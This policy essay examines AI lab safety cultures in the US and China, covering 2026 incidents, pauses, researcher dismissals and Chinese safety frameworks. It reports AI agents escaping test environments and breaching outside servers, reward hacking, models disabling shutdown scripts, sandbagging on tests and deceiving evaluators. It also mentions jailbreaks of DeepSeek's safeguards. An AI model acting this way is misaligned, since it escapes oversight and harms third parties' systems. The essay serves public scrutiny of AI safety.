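The sequence resembles the O-ring erosion before Challenger, since people saw a barrier fail and continued the work. The right remedy depends on why they continued. OpenAI needed a stricter standard for acceptable risk if managers reviewed the warning and accepted the risk, or a better way to report problems if the warning never reached anyone with the authority to stop the test. An outside investigation could determine which happened, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91 pages explain a great deal about the agents,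 but the weeks in which people missed the signs fell outside their assignment, so the public depends on OpenAI for an account of those weeks.

In August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised more secure research systems, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and more work on alignment. The second reason the company gave for caution was that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

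On 20 September another model got past the barriers during training and gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI reacted much faster. A second model monitoring the training detected the problem, and the company halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the safety policy OpenAI published in November, describes the pause. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, covers the company's new central control for stopping research jobs within 35 seconds. If that control fails, research on frontier models stops until the control is working again. Every job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.

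| | Warning in May | Warning in September |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what noticed | An internal team | An automated monitor |
| First response | OpenAI let the evaluation continue | OpenAI stopped the training run |
| Wider pause | Two weeks for some training, announced in August | 11 days for the most capable models |
| Changes afterwards | More secure systems and more monitoring | No internet access during training |

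OpenAI seems to have learned something, but reporters, regulators and rival laboratories were all watching it by September, and nobody can tell how it would have reacted without that scrutiny. The Insider also relied on the company's own description of how well its new control works.

Other laboratories had similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which may have prompted Anthropic to look through its old test records. Anthropic later halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* also mentions reported incidents involving Google's models. In September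 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

### Reading a disclosure or a pause

The number of disclosures is a poor measure of a laboratory's safety culture. As in a hospital, more reports may mean more accidents or less hiding, and a laboratory that reports nothing may not be looking. The details are more informative. It is a good sign when staff find the problem before an outsider does and stop work quickly, and when the laboratory admits mistakes that nobody else could have discovered. By that standard, Hugging Face's experience reflects badly on OpenAI's conduct in July. OpenAI's admission in August that staff had known since May is somewhat to its credit, although it must have expected awkward questions from the investigators it had invited.

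The pauses are better evidence than the disclosures because pausing delayed the laboratories' own work. Anthropic had withdrawn its written promise to pause, yet it paused some of its training in the summer. OpenAI had given itself permission to relax its rules if a competitor did, and it also paused. So a laboratory can halt important work during a race without being legally required to.

But both companies had strong selfish reasons to do so. An AI system that breaks into other companies can lead to lawsuits and investigations, and in an incident like OpenAI's it may damage the developer's own systems. The harder test would be a danger that only insiders knew about and that mainly threatened other people. The pauses were also short. The plan to stop when danger appears may require a laboratory to wait for months or years while its rivals catch up, and an 11-day pause is very little evidence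 of whether OpenAI would do that.

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an important product that was not good enough at staying within the limits users set. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence, and nearly two months is a serious delay in this industry. An outsider would need to see the test results for both models to know whether the second was safe enough to release or was released only because it was overdue.

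### The quarrel over iterative deployment

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which argued that new rules and laws would not be enough and that the industry needed to talk about culture. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had led the drafting of its current frontier safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He had read more of the company's safety results than almost anyone.

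Robinson's most concrete complaint was about hiring. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of helping the financial system grow without collapsing. Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, knows of no such people at Anthropic or Google either. This is one of the few claims about culture that a company could easily disprove, by naming such people. Robinson wanted laboratories to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that an ordinary human mistake could not cause a disaster.

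He also attacked iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. The approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and those failures grow as systems become more capable. If a company learned enough to halve the number of serious failures every year, but each failure did three times as much damage as the year before, the total damage would still rise by half every year.

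OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, Financial Express reported. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company pointed to its work with outside evaluators and to closer monitoring during training. The pauses support part of this answer. But OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's servers, so it can hardly claim that it had always kept their abilities within what it could manage.

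Robinson's former colleagues took up the argument online. Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment", which he thought people had treated as permission to be sloppy. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. He objects to releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up the release without teaching anyone anything.

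An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon replied that iterative deployment had been a "massive success", arguing that if the world now knows AI is too dangerous to scale up much further, it learned this through iterative deployment. This is a reasonable defence of releasing GPT-3, whose failures were mostly small and easy to see, but a much weaker one for systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible. The defence also depends on a company acting on what it learns, which OpenAI did not do in May.

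Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, conceded the most. He said Robinson's central criticism was correct because professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI. He added that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. It is a good sign that an employee could say this in public.

The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, and an unreleased research model carried out most of it, so slower product launches alone would not have prevented it. Robinson's wider point about trial and error still applies, because staff assumed that failures in the test environment would do little harm, when it was in fact connected to other people's computers.

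Aviation specialists could help with much of this, since they routinely use near-miss reports and the authority to stop work. But they can't tell a laboratory how to build a model that behaves well when nobody is watching. On a New York Times podcast, Robinson called alignment a science problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, and in his essay he calls for new science before companies build much more capable systems. Mowshowitz thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for superintelligence. If so, the most important effect a good culture could have is to make a laboratory willing to wait.

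According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should perhaps have stayed to fight for change, but found this almost impossible at the speed the company was moving. Other staff who tried to change things from inside had just lost their jobs.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) confirms the dismissals, but the two sides disagree about the reason. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock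 their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

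OpenAI's research leaders said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. The leaders denied that anyone had lost a job for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints their full statement, in which they also promise to embed outside assessors in the company.

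Either account could be true. A laboratory has to protect its designs, partly because a leak could help careless developers. Disappearing messages look suspicious in an investigation, but they are also a common privacy setting. A company that wanted to remove three awkward critics could make the same accusation. OpenAI has not published the evidence, possibly for legal reasons.

But colleagues saw OpenAI dismiss its main contact with an outside investigator soon after the investigation, and they will react to that. On 11 September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. He lost his job about three weeks later. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the researchers' fear that such dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting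 someone independent examine the evidence and say publicly whether it supports the company's account.

### Protection for people who speak

The law gives employees in this position patchy protection. California's SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a confidential portal that the state's attorney general invited AI workers to use, anonymously if they wish.

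A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. That would fill much of the gap criticized in the 2024 letter. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

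In October 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in London found that their contracts forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. British law voids any such clause to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which includes reporting dangers to health and safety. But IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes an employee who thought the clause frightened people even if no court would enforce it. Google removed the lifelong restriction for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged. An executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left.

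These cases are also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, just as they can't with the three researchers. A strong whistleblower law would at least give such people a tribunal that could demand evidence from both sides.

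### Staff who want the government to step in

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His departure raises doubts about how much a safety culture can achieve, because Anthropic has probably tried harder than its rivals to build one. Mowshowitz finds its technical staff noticeably more responsible than those elsewhere, but he has also met employees who assume they will manage somehow because they are more competent than their competitors. These are one observer's impressions, though the overconfidence he describes would be dangerous in any laboratory.

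Mowshowitz thinks Coxon's resignation made it easier for others to say what they already believed. Many laboratory employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Wang, who counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier laboratory employees. Her guess implies that these laboratories employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people in total.

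Most of their colleagues did not sign. Some presumably disagreed, while others may have feared for their careers or never seen the letter. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the demand for Altman's return in 2023, so these workers can act together when nearly all of them agree. Still, it is remarkable that more than a thousand people asked the government to restrain their own industry. They also took a side in the argument over culture and rules, because people who trusted their employers to slow down voluntarily would have less need to ask the government.

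The US government has so far left most of the decisions to the companies. In late September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to regulate themselves. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a distraction. He said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that companies could already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. Liability would give managers a reason to be careful, as in the $12 billion example, but it works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has and nobody could sue after human extinction.

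Laws that apply only when a company releases a model leave another gap. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face attack. Before a release, a laboratory's staff may be the only people who can raise an alarm.

Outside assessors who work inside the company could narrow that gap. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access like that of its own employees, including office space and internal tools. It tells its employees to share information with them, except in a few categories such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood, though METR said the company redacted some of the findings it could share. Assessors will learn little if employees are afraid to talk to them. A written list of what staff may tell them, like Anthropic's, would help. So would a rule that the company cannot dismiss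 someone over a conversation with an assessor until an independent person has reviewed the case.

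## Safety norms in Chinese research and Chinese laboratories

Much of what outsiders know about safety inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes from resignations, open letters and the companies' own incident reports. Chinese laboratories produce far less of this material, so foreigners tend to judge them by statements from famous scientists, regulators or Xi Jinping, who don't speak for the companies. A few Chinese scientists have written for a decade about machines escaping human control, state-backed institutes now test for dangerous abilities, and regulators have added loss of control to their official list of risks. But the companies that build the models seem to give these risks the least attention.

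### Scientists who took the risk seriously early

Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. In 2015 he wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to a "superbrain" that would match or surpass the human brain, and that it might repeatedly improve itself. He was hopeful about the result but admitted that nobody knew whether people would meet "angels or devils".

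In 2021 Huang and six others published a paper on technical defences against the risks of artificial general intelligence. One co-author was Gao Wen, the director of another major laboratory, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites as an early example of concern among China's leading scientists. The paper named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. It was also muddled. In one paragraph it called evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give machines human values, and in the next it called this extremely difficult, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

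Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. He has since argued for stronger defences instead of slower progress. But his institute, BAAI, has produced little safety research, so his concern has had little visible effect on how it spends its money.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s, worries more about existing technology. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers cannot reliably predict or correct what a neural network does. He also sees a conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a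 company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a financial reason to stress the danger.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is best known for the "AI-45° Law". He wants progress to follow a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety, so that neither gets ahead of the other. The rule is hard to apply because the two axes have no common unit. Zhou has also put resources into safety, and his laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Some of its work is less novel than he suggests. He has talked of moving from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", but the laboratory trained its main example, SafeWork-R1, in much the same way as other developers train their models.

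Zeng Yi and Xue Lan work closer to government. Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic and existential risks. Xue, a policy scholar, leads a Tsinghua institute that works on international standards for testing AI and on cooperation across borders.

Scientists in China seldom contradict the Party openly, and some repeat what officials want to hear, so their public statements need careful reading. But Huang, Zhou and Zhang made most of these remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences and did not try to publicise them abroad, so the remarks were probably not meant to impress foreigners. Some of the speakers may still have wanted to look far-sighted. The speakers are also eminent and secure in their positions, so their views are weak evidence of what young engineers at companies such as Alibaba think.

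### Who writes the safety papers, and who pays

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups had written a substantial share of them. The subjects included removing dangerous knowledge from models, testing whether models could help someone misuse biology or chemistry, and looking for signs of power-seeking or self-awareness. Concordia AI judged that the quality and relevance of this work had increased substantially.

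Such a count depends on where one draws the line between frontier safety and ordinary reliability. A reader who replied to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* searched a map of scientific literature made by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and found only eight clusters of safety research in which more than a tenth of the papers came from China. The relevant clusters dealt mostly with deliberate attacks on models, hidden backdoors, explaining a model's decisions, and safe reinforcement learning. These are established, useful engineering subjects, but a researcher can spend a career on them without considering loss of control.

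Lack of money may limit AI safety work in China more than researchers' opinions do. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a writer who lived in Beijing describes meeting talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full time, but had nowhere to do so apart from badly funded doctorates and a handful of jobs. The writer calls it "more of a hobby" in China, whereas people in San Francisco or London can earn a good salary doing it.

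One or two of China's 539 billionaires could fund a sizeable field of safety research. But the Charity Law of 2016 places charitable work under the Party's leadership, and the government wants private donors to support services it has approved rather than set their own agenda. Safety research therefore depends on the state, or on companies that sell safety testing. Foreign foundations can't easily take the place of private Chinese donors, because their money may discredit whoever accepts it.

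If ChinaTalk is right, surveys of Chinese opinion will underestimate how much safety research China could produce, because some people who want to do it have taken other jobs. A domestic fund could test this by paying for a hundred independent positions. If few good researchers applied, lack of interest would be the better explanation.

### An association for talking to foreigners

Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes after the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institutes test powerful models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs CnAISDA's history from dozens of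 interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

The Bletchley summit and the signatures of prominent Chinese figures on a global statement about the risk of human extinction gave people a reason to listen to the small group of Chinese scientists behind the association. Once other countries had institutes to talk to one another, China needed a representative. The scientists and their allies offered a body that could fill this role without restricting Chinese companies.

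CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Tsinghua has the central role, and the association's address and telephone number are both there. The most surprising member, a centre under the industry ministry, has little connection with AI and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, or speak for economic development among the many people concerned with safety.

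As of mid-2025, the association did not test models. It represented China abroad and advised the government, which, according to Singer and colleagues, probably supported it mainly to take part in international discussions. The association could still draw attention to AI safety within China. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it hosted the first main session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

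Several of its members do test models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, says that training its own large models helps the laboratory evaluate models, because a good evaluator needs to know how a model's behaviour changes with its settings, how safety training affects its other abilities, and whether the test questions have leaked into the training data. The laboratory's OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models.

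In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The laboratory then tested recent models for dangers including cyberattack, deception, self-replication and persuasion. None of the models crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The framework closely resembles the frontier safety policies of Western companies, except that the laboratory applied it to other developers' models as well as its own.

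Shanghai AI Laboratory can't make developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek act on its evaluation results. There is little public evidence that it has a legal right to see their models before release, or that a bad result would affect a regulator's approval. It also competes with the companies whose models it would be judging. CAICT's safety assessments are similarly limited, since companies choose whether to register for them (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

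### What companies promise and what they publish

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI industry alliance. Their promises included setting up safety teams, attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and being more open about risks. Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and America in these commitments, a phrase the China Media Project quotes with some scepticism.

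But a promise to test a model is a weaker commitment than a policy on what to do if the test finds a serious risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared how eight developers make decisions about serious risks. It listed a published risk framework for each of the five American and British developers but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

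SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier language model that covered cyberattack, biology and loss of control together. A more favorable count by Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies had reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

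The two counts are compatible. The nine companies had released about 95 models each, so a company that published results for a single flagship model would meet Concordia AI's criterion but have results for almost none of its models in SemiAnalysis's count. The lower figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it goes back to 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests. Nobody has made the same count for American companies, and companies may also have run tests without publishing them. Even so, half of the leading companies published no test results in a year when AI agents were breaking into real businesses.

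Conversations at the laboratories fit the low figures. After visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin reported that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority. He also reported that they already find those rules burdensome and that loss of control is largely absent from their plans. This is one visitor's summary of private conversations, but his hosts had reason to impress him and would have been more likely to exaggerate their interest in safety than to hide it. Chinese companies use foreign visits for publicity. When a group of Western AI experts toured several laboratories in May, an unnamed source told The Beijing News that the visit was a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*.

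If companies mainly follow rules, they will probably do best on whatever the rules cover. DeepSeek's record offers some support for this. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from deep in the company's technical papers showing that users could get past its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate control system dealt with the problem, but an old trick for getting past ChatGPT's safeguards still worked on DeepSeek's website in about five minutes. The British government's AI Security Institute needed up to seven hours to get past the safeguards of some models it tested. DeepSeek would probably have fixed this sooner if it had been required to show a regulator that its model was safe on weapons as well as on politics.

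An accident at a Chinese laboratory might never become public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found only modest incidents in the laboratories' technical papers. Agents had exploited internet access that their test environments already allowed, and some had crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged outside computers. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American companies had no comprehensive federal duty to disclose incidents either, but two of them did.

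Concordia AI also runs a monitoring project that tests frontier models independently of their developers, and publishes the results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026 the project found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the project in July, so some of the increase may come from harder tests. The trends describe frontier models in general, so they are not evidence that Chinese models are worse than American ones.

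### Four signs of change

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model almost as good at hacking as its American rivals. The company usually lets anyone download its models immediately. This time it limited the most sensitive functions to vetted security partners and delayed the full model's release. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

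Z.ai's delay resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and has the same weakness. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed the model once it was public (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The delay was useful only if software companies used the time to fix their products. Z.ai tried to help by publishing a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities the model had found in 269 open-source projects, but this was more disclosure than the system around it allowed. As Colville notes, the list later disappeared from the company's website, and the company now sends new findings to state databases.

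The other signs came in October. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department. Moonshot limited how far its Kimi models will help with offensive hacking. DeepSeek described how it reduces reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. For example, in 2016 an OpenAI agent learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. OpenAI has identified reward hacking as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face.

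Reward hacking is a good subject for contact between laboratories because every developer has the problem and wants to solve it. An agent that cheats on a programming test annoys customers and could be dangerous. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen models concluded in June that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Western alignment researchers have made a similar argument for years, and the Alibaba team reached its conclusion through the ordinary work of making a coding product.

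For the same reason, none of this proves that the companies have begun to worry about loss of control. Limits on hacking protect a company from blame, and a department may have little power. If ByteDance's new staff delayed a profitable product, that would be stronger evidence. The laboratories have had a direct warning, since researchers said in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Moonshot's response to that finding would be better evidence of its safety culture than its limits on hacking are.

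### Loss of control in an official framework

China's main regulator of AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Since 2024 it has guided the annual AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the CAC, a standards committee known as TC260 and the national computer emergency team, produced the second edition in September 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It added a principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, and wrote that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily).

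TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. It appeared on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The preface says AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. A later passage says that, to complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. It gives examples from industry reports, in which some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, some did worse on purpose when they detected that they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems.

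A Western safety researcher could have written the framework's passage on deception. The framework also calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks, and says that AI must always remain under human control. But its general principles put innovation and development first, and it creates no binding duties that depend on how capable a model is. A company would not break any law merely by ignoring the passage on deception.

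Such frameworks can still matter, because their ideas may later appear in technical standards and then in rules. In May 2026 three government bodies also issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to get better at noticing, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper behaviour. China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first in the world.

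The details of that standard should show how seriously regulators take the risk that agents might resist human control. If it requires an independent check that people can interrupt an agent even when the agent has a reason to resist, officials will have made that concern an engineering requirement. A standard that deals mainly with leaked data and unauthorised tools would be useful for other purposes. An earlier TC260 report on agents concentrated on such near-term problems, though it also suggested limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

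China's existing binding rules on AI are strict. Companies must register public-facing models, pass a series of tests before release, and label AI-generated content. But no law requires them to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

### Convergence, or two worries under one word

Tse thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke puts more weight on the difference. She argues that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is that people will use AI to tear society apart. The framework has something for both of them:

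| Risk in Framework 3.0 | Closest concern among Western safety researchers |
|---|---|
| Models that deceive evaluators or hide abilities | Scheming, and deliberately doing badly on tests |
| Models that resist being switched off | Loss of control |
| Safeguards that users can remove from open models | The same |
| Training data that leads a model to produce illegal content | A partial match, since Chinese law also bans much political speech |
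| Foreign export controls that cut off chips and software | None; this is a complaint about trade policy |

Evidence from outside the framework is also mixed. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from a group that campaigns for human rights in China, cites research showing that political requirements have spread through the technical standards for generative AI. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). The think tank also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

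That ranking came before the accidents of 2026, and officials have since sounded more worried. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get past test environments and attack real systems. Xi mentioned loss of control in July and told his American hosts in September that AI must remain under human control (Lee 2026, in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But when Graylin met people close to the regulators in July, they still took safety to mean information control.

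The convergence therefore looks partial. Officials quickly adopted the Western description of how an AI agent can go wrong once agents had failed in public. But they still also use "safety" in its political sense, and a regulator with limited staff has to divide its attention between technical and political risks. The most likely result is cooperation on agents that escape or hack, with little agreement on what a chatbot may say. That would be enough for many who want to engage Chinese researchers, as long as nobody mistakes it for full agreement.

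The companies are the main exception, because their commercial interest in reliable agents and their legal duty to censor give them little reason to prepare for a model more dangerous than the ones they sell today.

### Why American warnings meet scepticism

When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, China Daily described the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering the same day and called for safeguards against loss of control a day later (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

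The two statements are easier to reconcile if China was rejecting the United States and its proposed slowdown more than the idea that AI is dangerous. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, takes this view in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Distrust of American motives therefore explains China's reaction to a proposed slowdown well, but it explains much less about why a Chinese company doesn't publish its safety tests, which it could do without agreeing to anything.

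Another explanation is confidence in the state. Kuo, in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, writes that Beijing could simply "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible" if an AI went rogue. One interviewee for the same report said the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity or take away people's phones, and wondered how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat (Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian summary).

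This may well describe how many officials feel, but it's a poor reason to feel safe. Somebody has to notice a problem before shutting a model down, and the government's own framework says that models may hide their abilities from testers. Officials would also hesitate to cut off a city's power on ambiguous evidence. And Beijing can't switch off a Chinese open-weight model running on computers in Brazil. Schaefer says about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

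Chinese companies also expect the dangerous period to come later, although Chan notes that they too are trying to get AI to improve AI. Jie Cai, an AI safety researcher at Tsinghua, told the New York Times that people in the industry still think AI is at a very early stage and concentrate on capability and innovation. This explanation can be tested, because concern should grow if Chinese laboratories get more chips or if AI begins to do much of their research. If it is right, advocates of engagement would do better to share evidence about how fast self-improvement is going than to repeat arguments about extinction.

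Several people told Graylin that scarce computing power could also reduce safety work directly. That is plausible for long tests of AI agents, which can be expensive, but it can't explain the shortage of results from simpler tests. A company that can afford to train a frontier model also has the money to ask it a few thousand harmful questions and publish the answers.

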